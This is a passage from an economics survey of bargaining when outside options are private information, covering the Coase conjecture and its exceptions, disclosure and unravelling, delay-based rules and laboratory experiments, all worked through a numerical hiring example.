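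The two cases differ in whether the type of worker with the least to gain loses by waiting. A worker whose cost is 60 gains nothing at a wage of 60 and gets nothing by giving up, so they can wait indefinitely. A worker with another job at 60 loses 3 by waiting one period. The firm therefore learns in the first case that the remaining workers are hard to hire, whereas in the second it would learn that they are the most eager for the job, a pattern economists call positive selection. *From Bottom of the Barrel to Cream of the Crop* (Tirole, 2016) examines this kind of selection more generally and gives conditions under which the side that sets the terms does not later want to depart from the plan it would have committed to.

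The outside option need not be large. If the costs are again 20 and 60, and every worker has another job that pays 1 more than it costs them, a high type needs a wage of 61 and never gets more. It therefore leaves at once rather than wait a period for the same gain of 1. The firm then offers 21 and keeps to it, whereas without the outside option the low type's wage would be about 60.

Nava and Schiraldi (2019), in *Differentiated Durable Goods Monopoly*, suggest that the Coase conjecture, properly understood, covers both cases. They take it to predict that the market clears, so that everyone soon either buys something or leaves, without requiring the lowest possible price. This is a reasonable way to reconcile the theorems, but it gives up the conjecture's prediction about the wage, which matters most to the worker.

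### How much the result requires

Board and Pycia's argument requires every type to have a valuable outside option in every period. Fanning (2022), in *Outside options, reputations, and the partial success of the Coase conjecture*, notes that if some buyers, here workers, have no alternative, there are several equilibria. In some, the firm can set any single offer it likes, and in others its offers follow the Coasian pattern.

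Fanning also raises a more awkward problem, which arises if a worker can take the other job instead of starting talks with the firm. Of the types who start talks, the one with the best outside option never gets more than that option from them, and gets it later, so it would do better to stay away. The same is then true of the next type, and so on until no type starts talks. One way to avoid this conclusion is to assume that workers learn how much the firm's job is worth to them only when the talks begin.

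Alternatives can also help the firm. *Incomplete Information Bargaining with Outside Opportunities* (Fudenberg, Levine and Tirole, 1987) considers a seller who can drop one buyer and start again with another. In the hiring example with costs, suppose 40% of applicants are low types, δ is 0.95 and the firm can see a new applicant in each period. There is more than one equilibrium because applicants' expectations about whether the firm will move on are self-fulfilling. In one, the firm offers 20 to each applicant and moves on after a refusal. Low types accept because they won't get a second offer, and the firm earns about 74. In another, applicants expect the firm to stay and raise its offer, so they hold out. A new applicant is then worth no more than the current one, so the firm stays, pays 60 and earns 40.

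Alex Tabarrok and Tim Groseclose tested the Coase conjecture in the field, as described on Marginal Revolution. They chose e-books because e-books last, cost almost nothing to copy, are hard to resell and can change price at any time. They used the prices of out-of-copyright e-books as a measure of cost. Prices of other e-books start far above that level and don't fall steadily, and sales go on for many periods. Tabarrok thinks publishers can simply commit to a price. Groseclose prefers Board and Pycia's explanation, because a reader who doesn't buy a book can borrow it, rent the film or read something else, and may never come back. The test is strong evidence against the conjecture as a description of such markets, but it doesn't separate these two explanations. A publisher with thousands of titles also has more reason to protect its reputation than a firm filling one job.

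### When the other job has not arrived yet

Many people start negotiating before they have another offer. *Coasian Bargaining with An Arriving Outside Option* (Hwang and Li, 2013) assumes that the outside option arrives at a random time and is worth the same to every type.

Suppose the job costs the worker 20 or 60, and the worker's other job is worth 10 after its own costs. If the other job is available from the start, Board and Pycia's result applies, and the firm offers 30, hires only low types and earns 52.5. Now suppose the other job arrives at random, and waiting for it reduces its value to the worker by 5% on average, to 9.5. If the firm can revise its offers very quickly, its first offer is close to 69.5, the high type's cost plus 9.5, and it earns only 30.5. This holds even if the other job usually arrives within the hour, provided the firm can make many offers in that hour. The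 other job almost certainly won't arrive between one offer and the next, so a worker loses almost nothing by waiting for the next offer. Board and Pycia's result therefore applies only when a worker's alternative arrives faster than the firm can revise its offer.

Board and Pycia's argument applies once the other job has arrived and the firm knows it. This can give the firm a reason to make no offer at first. If it can make an offer after the job arrives but before the worker decides whether to leave, it can wait, offer 30 and earn 52.5 a little later, which is better than earning 30.5 now.

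If the firm can't see whether the worker's outside option has arrived, it has to draw inferences from the worker's staying. Hwang and Li show that a Coasian equilibrium exists when offers are frequent, but other equilibria may exist. In *Delay in Selling to Buyers with Outside Options*, Chang (2016) found such equilibria that are profitable for the seller, in a model where the value of a buyer's outside option depends on the buyer's type.

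Chang's firm can gain from delay. Suppose three quarters of workers find the job costless and could earn 30 elsewhere, while the rest bear a cost of 50 and have an alternative worth 10. The firm can offer 30 now and 75 after a delay so long that gains are worth only 40% as much. Workers in the smaller group wait, because their gain of 25 after the cost of the job is then worth 10, as much as their alternative. The others don't gain by waiting, since 75 is then worth 30. The firm earns an average of 55, compared with 52.5 if it hires only the larger group. A lottery for the job wouldn't work as well, because a worker who lost could still earn 30 elsewhere, whereas a worker who waits has to put off that other job.

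If the alternatives are always available, the firm can carry out this plan only by committing to it. If they arrive at random, quickly but unseen, the firm can come close to the plan without commitment, because workers would respond to any departure from it by switching to the Coasian equilibrium. Chang concludes that a seller who can't commit should approach customers before its competitors do.

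### Deadlock

In the hiring example, the other jobs pay 20 or 60 depending on the type. Hwang (2013), in *A Theory of Bargaining Deadlock*, studied similar alternatives that arrive at random and that only the informed side sees. In Hwang's example, an entrepreneur who knows how good a company is tries to sell it to an investment fund. A competitor who understands the business may appear, and would offer more for a good company than for a bad one.

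When a worker refuses the firm's offer, that suggests a high type, but if the worker also hasn't left, that suggests a low type, because a high type takes its other job as soon as it arrives. In Hwang's deadlock equilibrium, the two effects cancel and the firm stops learning about the worker's type.

Suppose waiting for the other job again costs 5% on average, so a high type accepts 57 before that job arrives. If the firm can make offers very quickly, it starts with offers close to 20, and about 42% of workers, all of them low types, accept almost at once. High types then make up 43% of those who remain. The firm is now indifferent between offering 57, which ends the talks and earns it 43, and holding out at 20, but it nearly always holds out. From then on, low types accept 20 at the same rate as high types leave, so the proportions don't change. The talks last about as long as it takes another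 job to arrive, and about 97% of high types leave before the firm offers 57.

Everyone in the model calculates correctly, and the firm knows that a deal is better for both sides. Yet the parties repeat the same offer and refusal until bargaining suddenly ends, which looks like stubbornness from the outside. Hwang's result requires the alternatives to arrive often and to differ enough between types. A Coasian equilibrium may also exist, but under stronger conditions all equilibria involve similar waste.

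### If the worker makes offers too

The models in this section let only the uninformed side make offers. This is a severe restriction, since real workers propose wages as often as firms do, but without it the theory predicts very little.

Suppose the two sides take turns making offers, and the worker's cost is again either 20 or 60. If the firm knew it faced a low type, they would split the gain of 80 and the wage would be about 60. Now suppose everyone expects workers of both types to ask for 65. If a worker asks for 66 instead, Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities, doesn't apply, because the firm gave that request zero probability. The firm may therefore conclude anything about the worker's type. If it concludes that only a low type would ask for 66, it won't pay more than about 60, so no worker asks for more than 65. The firm accepts 65, because after a refusal the worker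 would only ask for it again. The same reasoning supports an expected wage of 62 or 68.

Rubinstein (1985) found multiple equilibria in a model of alternating offers where one player's patience is private information, and used additional axioms to choose among them. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (2015) note in *One‐sided uncertainty and delay in reputational bargaining* that two possible levels of patience are enough to produce multiple equilibria.

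Fanning's remedy is to assume that each side has a small chance of being stubborn, always demanding the same terms and never backing down. An ordinary worker can then imitate a stubborn one, and the firm can't treat the demand as proof of a low type, because a stubborn worker would make it too. Each side waits for the other to give in, and the one whose terms are less generous has more reason to do so first. The 2026 *Econometrica* version shows that, as the chance of stubbornness approaches zero, the seller in effect makes a final offer but can't charge more than the buyer's lowest outside option or half the buyer's lowest value, whichever is larger.

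In the hiring example, the limit means that the firm can't offer less than 50. Only low types would accept 50, so that offer would earn the firm 37.5, while an offer of 60 earns it 40. It therefore pays 60, whereas Board and Pycia's model predicts 20. If more than 80% of workers were low types, the firm would offer 50 and the high types would leave. The outside option principle also gave a wage of 50 when the firm knew that the worker's outside option was 20, so on this point letting both sides make offers matters more than the private information does.

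Another common restriction is a known minimum gain, which ensures that the talks have a last offer. It is also common to assume only two types, which keeps the calculations short because a single probability then describes the firm's beliefs. With many types, one has to find the workers' rule for accepting offers and the firm's best sequence of offers together. But assuming two types can mislead. Fanning's limit requires the possible values of a deal to be close together. When they are far apart, the uninformed side can sometimes get much better terms, because no type in between would demand a moderate compromise.

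## Assumptions about what the parties know

Restricting who makes offers or how many types there are keeps a bargaining model solvable. Theorists can also simplify what the parties know, most drastically by dropping the private information altogether.

### Treating the outside option as known

Many applied models take a wage or a price from the Nash solution, which assumes that each side knows the other's fallback. In the basic model of job search, a worker's fallback is to stay unemployed and keep looking. All unemployed workers are alike in that model, so firms know what this fallback is worth and the assumption is harmless.

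Kim describes a similar case in finance. In 2005, Darrell Duffie, Nicolae Gârleanu and Lasse Heje Pedersen modelled over-the-counter markets, where investors trade directly with each other instead of through an exchange. Everyone in their model knows what the asset is worth to each kind of investor, and only owners who are short of cash sell. A buyer therefore knows the outside option of anyone who offers to sell.

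The shortcut fails when owners also know something about the asset's quality. In Kim's example, the full-information Nash prices are 20 or 25 for a bad asset and 40 or 45 for a good one, depending on whether the owner needs cash. If buyers took owners at their word, every owner would claim to have a good asset and no need for cash, and charge 45. Seven assets in ten are bad, so the average asset is worth 36 to a buyer. Buyers would lose an average of 9 per trade and stop buying. In the hiring example, a firm that makes the same mistake pays everyone 80 and still earns 20, so it may never notice.

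How far the shortcut misleads an economist depends on how the parties actually bargain. If the firm and its workers follow Myerson's neutral solution, the shortcut gives the correct average payoff for each type and comes close on the average wage of those hired, predicting 65 when the actual figure is 65.7. But it also predicts that the firm hires everyone, when one worker in eight goes elsewhere, and that the high types who are hired earn 80, when they earn 100.

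Suppose the firm pays everyone 65. An economist who uses the Nash formula to infer outside options from wages would conclude that every worker has an outside option of 30, which no worker has. If the firm instead makes a final offer of 20, only low types take the job, and their wage equals their outside option. The economist would conclude that workers have no bargaining power, and would miss the quarter of applicants who left.

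The assumption that both sides know the outside option is safer for estimating average wages than for estimating their spread, and it can't explain why bargaining breaks down. It is most plausible when something public, such as a legal minimum or a published pay scale, sets the outside option.

### Knowing the total gain

A weaker assumption is that the parties know how much they can gain in total but not which deal achieves it. Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing (2016), in *A Theory of Efficient Negotiations*, give the example of Alice, who has four rugs she might sell to Bob. Each rug is worth 0 or 8 to her and 2 or 10 to him, and each of the four combinations occurs exactly once. Both know this, but neither knows the other's value for any particular rug. They gain the most, 14 in total, if Bob buys every rug except the one worth 8 to Alice and 2 to him.

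Alice can offer Bob three rugs for 15, the two that are worth nothing to her and one of the others, which he chooses. He chooses the one he values at 10. The three rugs are then worth 22 to him and 8 to her, so each gains 7. Alice doesn't need to find out Bob's values, because he makes the only choice that depends on them.

Jackson and colleagues proved that, under certain bargaining rules, the two sides agree at once on an efficient deal in every equilibrium and split the total as they would with full information. The two sides must take turns making offers, and they must be able either to price every combination or to state their own values and ask for a net gain. If they expected any waste, one of them could propose a deal that both knew was better.

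The result fails if they bargain over each rug separately. To be sure of selling both rugs that are worth nothing to her, Alice could ask at most 2 for each. She would rather ask for more, sell Bob the one he values at 10, and lower the price of the other later. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023) found in the laboratory that good agreements likewise depended on letting people trade bundles.

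The assumption that the parties know the total gain is most plausible when a negotiation covers many unrelated issues, because high and low values then tend to cancel out. If the values of four rugs were independent, the total gain would average 14 with a standard deviation of 7.7. With 100 rugs, it would average 350 with a standard deviation of 38. Jackson and colleagues found that slight uncertainty about the total allows many other equilibria, in which people draw extreme conclusions from unexpected offers. Assuming that people occasionally make mistakes removes these equilibria. The published version, *Negotiations with Multidimensional Uncertainty and the Efficiency of Integrated Deals* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues, 2025), also covers totals that the parties don't know.

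Pęski calls a known total gain a strong assumption, because it removes the reason to lie. It also excludes the hiring example, where the firm doesn't know whether the total gain is 80 or 40.

The assumption does fit a firm that hires 1,000 workers through a union, if the union knows its members' options. About 750 members have an option of 20 and about 250 have one of 60, so the total gain is very likely within 2% of 70,000. An even split of the gain gives a wage bill of about 65,000, which the union can divide into the full-information wages of 60 for each low type and 80 for each high type, and nobody loses a job. But if the union can't see its members' options, they have the same reason to exaggerate their options to the union as they had to the firm.

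### Proving the outside option

Suppose instead that the worker can show the firm a written offer from the other employer, and can hide the offer but can't forge it. Suppose also that the wage is halfway between 100 and the firm's estimate of the worker's outside option.

If nobody shows a letter, the firm's estimate is 30 and the wage is 65. A high type can get 80 by showing the letter. The firm then infers that workers who show nothing are low types, and pays them 60. These are the full-information wages again, and the firm hires everyone. Van Damme and Lang's theorem doesn't apply, because a low type can no longer imitate a high type.

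The same reasoning works step by step with more types. Suppose options of 20, 40 and 60 are equally likely. If everyone stays silent, the firm's estimate is 40 and the wage is 70, so the workers with 60 show their letters and get 80. The estimate for the rest falls to 30 and their wage to 65, so the workers with 40 show their letters and get 70. The workers with 20 get 60 whether they show their letters or not. Economists call this unravelling, and *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) traces the argument to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981.

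In the hiring example, proof raises the wages of high types and lowers those of low types. The average wage stays at 65 because a flat wage of 65 already hires everyone. Proof adds value when the flat wage would not hire everyone. For example, if the better outside job pays 80, a high type refuses the flat wage but accepts the 90 offered with a letter.

Unravelling stops if some workers have good offers but no letter to prove it. Suppose half of the high types have only a spoken offer. Most workers without a letter are then low types, so the firm estimates their average outside option at 25.7 and pays them 62.9. Low types get 2.9 more than they would if the firm could identify them, and high types without a letter get 17.1 less than those with one. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes this as a common finding: people don't reveal everything if they might lack evidence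 and can't prove that they lack it.

Proof can also be costly, for example if asking the other employer for a letter delays its offer. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), full disclosure can survive such costs only if no type gains by staying silent and being taken for the weakest type. In the hiring example, a letter raises the high type's wage from 60 to 80, so it must cost less than 20. But a worker with an outside option of 22 would gain only 1 by proving it. If options can lie anywhere above 20, any fixed cost keeps workers with options close to 20 silent.

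### When proof earns nothing

Unravelling also requires that the worker gain by proving a better option. If the firm makes a final offer, a high type who shows the letter gets 60, which is no better than leaving. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang show that in this case, if workers can prove any true statement about their options, almost any payoffs they could achieve by committing in advance to a rule for releasing information are also possible in equilibrium without commitment.

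Suppose workers' outside options are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Without evidence, the firm offers 50 and workers gain 12.5 on average. Now suppose workers with options between 50 and 75 prove only that their option is at least 50, those between 75 and 87.5 prove only that it is at least 75, and so on. Workers below 50 prove nothing. The firm's best offer to each group is the top of that group's range, which is 50 for workers who prove nothing, 75 for the next group and 87.5 for the one after that, so it hires everyone. Workers gain 16.7 on average, and the firm gains 33.3 instead of 25. Nobody has a reason to prove more, because if a worker proved that their option was at least 60, the firm would assume it was exactly 60 and offer only 60.

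In another equilibrium, the firm takes silence to mean an option of 0, every worker reveals everything, and the firm keeps the whole gain of 50. Workers' average gain can be anywhere from 0 to about 25, so being able to prove their options may leave them worse off. Glode, Opp and Zhang (2018), in *Voluntary disclosure in bilateral transactions*, found that when the other side has market power, the best disclosure plan for the informed side is partial and leads to efficient trade.

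The parties may also be able to check the facts later, when they carry out the agreement, as de Clippel and colleagues assume. Okada (2013), in *A Non-cooperative Bargaining Theory with Incomplete Information*, found an equilibrium for this case in which the parties agree at once and the terms approach the Nash solution for their true types. In the hiring example, the contract would promise 60 or 80, depending on what the firm later learned. Such checks are easier to imagine for the quality of a component than for an outside option, because nobody observes what the other job would have paid once the worker has turned it down.

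### Shared beliefs

In the hiring example, the worker knows that the firm puts the chance of a low type at 3/4. Theorists usually assume such a common prior, meaning that both sides start from the same probabilities and know that they do. The assumption matters because the firm's plans, such as its choice between final offers of 20 and 60, depend on those probabilities.

Feinberg and Skrzypacz (2005), in *Uncertainty about Uncertainty and Delay in Bargaining*, let the uninformed side's beliefs be private too. They found that agreement can then be delayed even if that side makes frequent offers, which contradicts the Coase conjecture. If the informed side thinks the other may already know its type, delay must occur in every equilibrium in one class. In the hiring example, a firm that has learned that the worker's cost is 20 has no reason to raise its offer to 60. A firm that hasn't learned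 the cost wants to appear as if it has, and the worker can tell the two apart only by waiting.

The parties may also disagree about their prospects. Suppose two people are dividing 100, a day's delay reduces the value by 10%, and each is 90% sure of being the one to make a final offer tomorrow. Each expects 90 tomorrow, which is worth 81 today, so no split of 100 satisfies both. Such optimism does not always cause deadlock. Yildiz proved in *Bargaining without a Common Prior* that people agree immediately if they will remain optimistic for long enough.

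If the talks can go on indefinitely, and each side is always 90% sure of making the next offer, tomorrow's proposer will have to offer the other side enough to keep it from waiting for a turn. Being the proposer is therefore worth much less than it would be in a final round. Each side expects only 52.3 tomorrow, which is worth 47.1 today, so the 100 they are dividing is enough to satisfy both now. In later work, Yildiz found that optimists may still delay if each expects events to convince the other side. The 2003 theorem covers talks without outside options, so it doesn't show that two sides who disagree about the worker's alternatives would settle as quickly.

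Theorists also often assume that the two sides' types are independent, so one side's report can't be used to check the other's. Van Damme and Lang cite Sergei Severinov's result that an informed dictator can usually take the whole surplus when there are three or more players and their types are correlated. Their own theorem implies that a dictator dividing a sum of money with one other player can't do so if that player has more than one type and every combination of types is possible.

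### Doing without a prior

A rule that uses no prior avoids these problems. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2023), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information with the Help of Delay*, propose one in which both sides report their values and split the gain equally, but wait before they trade. The smaller the gain, the longer they wait. With two parties, the fraction of the gain that survives the delay is

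gain / largest possible gain

In the hiring example, the largest possible gain is 80. A worker who reports an outside option of 20 starts at once at a wage of 60. A worker who reports 60 gets a wage of 80, but after a delay that halves the value of the deal. If each month of delay reduces the deal's value by 5%, the delay lasts between 13 and 14 months. A worker whose outside option is 20 but who claims 60 gains half of 80 − 20, or 30, instead of the 40 from reporting honestly.

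To see why honesty is always best, suppose a worker with option w reports r. The wage is (100 + r)/2, and the delay leaves a fraction (100 − r)/80 of its value. The worker's gain is then

(100 − r)(100 + r − 2w)/160

which is largest when r equals w. The worker doesn't need to know anything about the firm's beliefs. The same average payoffs result if the parties draw a wage at random, evenly between 20 and 100, and the worker takes it or leaves it. Under that procedure, there is nothing to lie about.

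The rule loses an average of 5 out of a possible 70, compared with 3.3 for the earlier rule that pays 60 or 80 and hires two thirds of those who claim 60. It loses more because it has to keep every type between 20 and 60 honest, not just two. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk proved that with two parties the loss never exceeds a quarter of the largest possible gain. The high type reaches this limit, since the delay costs 20 out of 80. The limit rises to 38% with three parties and 47% with four.

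Schlag and Zapechelnyuk derive the rule from seven axioms. Among other things, honesty must be best whatever the others report, nobody may lose by taking part, and the delay may depend only on the total gain. The axioms imply equal sharing without assuming it. A flat wage of 70 would also keep workers honest, without any delay or prior, but one axiom rules it out by requiring the terms to depend only on what the parties report, not on which types were possible. A flat wage depends on the possible types because it has to be at least as high as the best outside option any worker might have. Someone who knows that no option exceeds 60 has little reason to ignore that, so the rule is more attractive when nobody knows the range.

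Delay raises van Damme and Lang's objection again. Once a worker has revealed an option of 60, both sides would prefer to start work immediately. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk describe an equilibrium of an alternating-offers game in which the parties wait anyway, because anyone who proposes an early start is taken for the type most eager to agree and gets nothing. This makes the delay credible without commitment, but it relies on the other side drawing a harsh conclusion from an unexpected offer, and such conclusions can support many other outcomes too.

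### Money and risk

Most of these results also assume that the parties can pay each other and care only about their average monetary gain. The total gain is then a single sum of money that they can divide as they like, and "equal gains" has a clear meaning. The assumption is reasonable for a large firm that fills many jobs, but less so for a worker whose income depends on one job.

The threat of a breakdown is more effective if the worker is cautious. Suppose the worker's utility is the square root of their income, and the firm pays 60 to workers who claim an outside option of 20 and 80 to those who claim 60. A low type who claims 60 risks ending up with 20, and a cautious worker dislikes this risk more than one who cares only about average income. The firm can therefore hire 73% of those who claim 60, instead of 67%. Some breakdowns are still necessary if both types are equally cautious,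 because they then rank every gamble over wages the same way.

That changes if the types differ in caution. Suppose the low type is cautious in this way and the high type cares only about the average wage. The firm can offer a choice between a certain wage of 60 and a coin toss between 20 and 120. The low type prefers the certain 60, and the high type prefers the coin toss, which averages 70. The firm hires both types for certain and still pays the high type more on average, which van Damme and Lang's theorem rules out when both sides know how each type values every agreement. The scheme works only if a high type who loses the toss can't refuse the wage of 20 and leave for the job that pays 60.

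## Laboratory experiments

Most of the theories described so far assume that people care only about money and reason several steps ahead. Economists can check these assumptions in a laboratory, where they choose each side's outside option and decide who knows it. The drawback is that the subjects are usually students bargaining for small sums.

### When both sides know the outside option

In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore and colleagues compared the outside option principle with the usual practice of using the option as the disagreement payoff, and found support for the principle. If a worker and a firm are dividing 100 and the worker's option is known to be 20, the principle predicts a wage of 50 and the usual practice predicts 60. Both subjects knew the option, so nobody could exaggerate it, and the experiment can't show whether the principle holds when the option is private.

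An outside option too small to matter under the principle can still matter when people doubt that the other side will ever give way. Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, had pairs of subjects take turns proposing how to divide a sum that shrank by 10% after each round. With self-interested players, the proposer should get 53%. In some sessions, subjects knew that some of the players were robots that always demanded 70%. In some sessions, either player could end the talks, which gave each of them a third of the sum. A third is less than the 47% that the responder should get, so by the principle the option should change nothing. But it is more than the 30% that a robot leaves, so a subject who faces a demand for 70% does better to leave than to give in, and nobody gains by pretending to be a robot.

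With robots, the outside option sharply reduced delay and demands for 70%. Without robots, subjects had no shared idea of what a stubborn player would demand, and the option shortened the talks but did not reduce aggressive demands. In both cases, subjects left more often than predicted, and some gave up money rather than accept an unequal offer. These exits cancelled out the benefit of faster agreement. Heggedal and colleagues attribute them to a dislike of unequal outcomes rather than stubbornness, since a subject who simply insisted on half would not leave for a third.

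### When only one side knows what it would do

In *Contracting under asymmetric information and externalities* (Nieken and Schmitz, 2023), one side's outside option was private information. One subject, the owner, could carry out a project that also benefited another subject, the neighbour. The owner was equally likely to earn 6 points from the project or lose 10, and only the owner knew which. The project was worth 14 points to the neighbour in some sessions and 24 in others, so going ahead always produced a total gain. The neighbour could pay the owner to go ahead. If they made no deal, the owner decided alone whether to do the project.

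In half the sessions, the neighbour made a single final offer. In the other half, the pair had three minutes to chat and exchange binding offers. The 320 students each played eight rounds of one of the four versions, always with a new partner. Five points were worth one euro, and students earned 17.26 euros on average.

This problem differs from the hiring example in that the neighbour's fallback depends on the owner's private information, because an owner with a profitable project will go ahead without being paid. The firm gets nothing without a deal, whichever type of worker it faces.

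A neighbour who offers 10 can expect every owner to accept. A neighbour who offers nothing still gets the benefit half the time. When the benefit is 24, paying 10 leaves 14, which is better than an average of 12. When it is 14, paying 10 leaves only 4, which is worse than an average of 7. The neighbour should therefore offer 10 or slightly more in the first case and nothing in the second. Profitable projects should always go ahead, and at least 94% did in every version. The results for costly projects were as follows:

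| Procedure | Neighbour's benefit | Costly projects carried out, predicted | Costly projects carried out, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final offer | 14 | 0% | 9% |
| Final offer | 24 | 100% | 51% |
| Free talk | 14 | 50% at most | 56% |
| Free talk | 24 | anything up to 100% | 69% |

The largest gap is for final offers when the benefit was 24. Neighbours offered less than 10 in 19% of cases, and an owner with a costly project has to refuse such an offer to avoid a loss. These owners also refused 38% of offers of 11, although accepting would have earned them one point, worth 20 cents, and the neighbour 13. When the benefit was 14, an offer of 11 also gave the owner one point but left the neighbour only 3, and owners always accepted it. This comparison suggests that owners disliked the inequality and were not merely careless with small sums, though few neighbours offered 11 when the benefit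 was 14.

Owners only mildly disliked earning less than the neighbour. Suppose an owner subtracts α times the neighbour's lead from their own payoff. An offer of 11 is then worth 1 − 12α, so owners who refused it had an α above 0.083. An offer of 12 is worth 2 − 10α, and every owner accepted it, so no α was above 0.2. The usual estimate of the average α, from experiments with final offers and no private information, is 0.85. Owners may have minded less here because they knew the neighbour could not see whether the project was costly.

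Some offers below 10 were sensible given how owners behaved, although Nieken and Schmitz think most such offers were mistakes, and neighbours did make fewer of them in later rounds. Owners with profitable projects accepted almost any positive offer, so an offer of 1 earned the neighbour about 11.5 on average. The most common offer, 11, earned only 10.5 after allowing for refusals. An offer of 12 earned 12 for certain, but few subjects seem to have found it.

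### More honesty than self-interest allows

Nieken and Schmitz calculate that with free talk and a benefit of 14, no procedure can lead owners to carry out more than half of the costly projects. Owners carried out 56%, which Nieken and Schmitz see as broadly confirming the theory. But their limit allows for agreements that forbid the owner to go ahead in some cases. In the experiment, subjects could only agree that the project would go ahead, and an owner was free to act after the talks failed. An owner with a profitable project could therefore claim that it was costly without risking anything.

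Suppose costly projects go ahead with probability q. Their owners need at least 10 each time, so the neighbour pays them at least 10q on average. Owners of profitable projects can get the same payments by behaving the same way, so the neighbour must pay them at least 10q too. The two kinds of project are equally common, so for each pair of one costly and one profitable project, the neighbour pays at least 20q and gains only 14q from the extra projects. A self-interested neighbour would therefore rather make no deals. Under the rules of the experiment the limit on q is zero, and 56% is far above it.

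This lowered the neighbours' earnings. They earned about 4.5 points per round, but would have earned about 5.3 by refusing every deal, even if only 75% of owners with profitable projects had then gone ahead, the share that did so after failed talks.

The deals were possible because owners lied less than they could have. An equal split of the gain means a payment of 12 for a costly project and 4 for a profitable one. Owners of costly projects asked for 12 in 83% of their opening offers, and owners of profitable projects did so in 49% of theirs. The neighbours' last offers averaged 9.9 to owners of costly projects and 6.0 to the others, so the neighbours learned some true information from the conversations. In models where lying carries no penalty, such as Fearon's model of crises, announcements alone should not have this effect.

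Pairs were more likely to go ahead with a costly project when the owner wrote that it was costly or appealed to trust and honesty, and less likely when the owner brought up fairness. Since owners chose what to write, this pattern doesn't show that the words changed the outcome. It's also unclear from the design whether neighbours paid because they believed the owners or because they didn't like to refuse. Free talk did help compared with a final offer, whichever benefit was at stake. With a benefit of 24, for example, pairs carried out 81% of costly projects in the last four rounds, compared with 61% under final offers.

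### Repeated offers, with and without somewhere to go

*Positive and Negative Selection in Bargaining* (Chang, Kim and Lim, 2026) reports an experiment with 268 students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. It tested the contrast between Board and Pycia's result, in which the informed side has an outside option, and the Coase conjecture, in which it has none.

A seller offered an item worth nothing to the seller and between 50 and 400 to the buyer, with every value equally likely. Only the buyer knew the value. After each refusal, the talks continued with probability 0.8, and otherwise both sides got nothing. In one version, the buyer had no outside option. In the other two, the buyer could leave at any time with 50 or 60. Everyone knew this amount, so the private information was how much more the buyer would gain from the item than from leaving. Subjects played seven matches,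 each with a new partner, and received the payoff from one match. They earned 115 Hong Kong dollars on average, or about 16 US dollars.

| | No outside option | Option worth 50 | Option worth 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First price, predicted | 122 | 175 | 170 |
| First price, observed | 237 | 211 | 194 |
| Seller's average profit, predicted | 76 | 88 | 83 |
| Seller's average profit, observed | 78 | 68 | 59 |
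| Rounds, predicted | more than 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rounds, observed | 2.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The outside option shortened the talks, and nearly all the buyers with the lowest values left at once, as in the first step of Board and Pycia's argument. The later steps of the argument did not hold. About half of the buyers for whom leaving was better than accepting the first price waited for another offer, as did 42% of those for whom accepting was better.

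The buyers were right to wait. When the option is worth 50, a seller should in theory cut the price by at most 12.5 after a refusal, but the average cut after a first price of 200 was about 43. A buyer who would gain 50 by accepting that price, the same as by leaving, could expect to gain 93 in the next round. Allowing for the one-in-five risk that the talks would end, waiting was worth about 74.

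Chang and colleagues also asked sellers, after each refusal, what range they thought the buyer's value was in. With an option of 50, a buyer whose value is below 62.5 should never wait, because even getting the item free in the next round would be worth less than 50 on average. Yet for about half the sellers, the average lower limit they gave was below such a threshold. These sellers had not concluded that the buyers with the lowest values were gone, so they expected a low-value buyer and cut the price. Their answers are only suggestive, since Chang and colleagues didn't pay for accuracy, but the buyers' behaviour supports them. When there was no option, the average value of the remaining buyers fell from 227 in the first round to 178 in the fourth. With an option of 50 it barely fell, and with an option of 60 it rose.

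A control version rules out two other explanations. The seller made one final offer, and a buyer who refused it took the outside option of 50. The average price was 167, not significantly different from the best price of 175, so sellers could set a good price when there was no next round. Buyers accepted almost exactly when accepting earned them more than refusing, so a dislike of unfair offers can have had little effect. The trouble therefore came from the prospect of further offers.

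The design can't distinguish between the remaining explanations. Some buyers may have expected the seller to make a mistake, others may have stayed out of stubbornness, and a few may have hoped that the seller would reward them for staying. Subjects may also not have reasoned far enough. Chang and colleagues show in a model that even a very small share of optimistic buyers can bring back delay and falling prices, because other buyers can imitate them. In a separate experiment with only two rounds, they found that few sellers updated their beliefs as Board and Pycia's argument requires, which favours the explanation that the reasoning is too long for most people.

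Chang and colleagues stress that sellers earned less when buyers had an outside option, the reverse of the prediction. This is weaker evidence than the refusals and price cuts, because an outside option also leaves less to gain from a sale. A seller who could commit to a price would earn 114 without the option, 88 with an option of 50 and 83 with one of 60. The sellers earned 68% of these amounts without an option and 78% or 72% with one, so the option did not clearly hurt them.

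When there was no outside option, the sellers' prices also differed from the theory, starting at nearly twice the predicted level and then falling. According to Chang and colleagues, most earlier tests of the Coase conjecture also found first prices that were too high. One exception is an experiment by Jack Fanning and Andrew Kloosterman, which relied on differences in how much unfairness people will tolerate instead of assigning private values. Subjects made better offers when they could bargain repeatedly than when they had one chance, as the conjecture predicts.

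The experiment by Chang and colleagues also doesn't cover the hiring example, since every buyer had the same alternative. When buyers' private information is whether they have a good alternative, those who pretend to have one give up something different by waiting.

### When the size of the gain is private

Camerer, Nave and Smith (2019), in *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, made the amount to be divided private information, rather than an outside option. They paired 110 students at two Californian universities for 120 rounds of bargaining. In each round, a pair divided a whole number of dollars from 1 to 6, each equally likely, and only one of them knew the sum. They had ten seconds to agree on the uninformed subject's payment by clicking on a scale. If they failed, both got nothing. Subjects received their earnings from a random 15% of the rounds, plus 5 dollars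 for taking part.

Unlike in bargaining with a private outside option, both sides here know what each gets if talks fail, but one side doesn't know how much a deal is worth. For people who care only about money, the arithmetic is the same. In the hiring example, an outside option of 20 or 60 leaves a gain of 80 or 40 to share, so a worker who exaggerates the option is like a subject who understates the sum. But subjects in this experiment have no outside option, so it can't show how people respond to a threat to leave. It also has an obvious fair split, half the money, whereas a firm and a worker with an outside option of 60 might disagree about whether fairness means half of 100 or half of the 40 that the deal adds.

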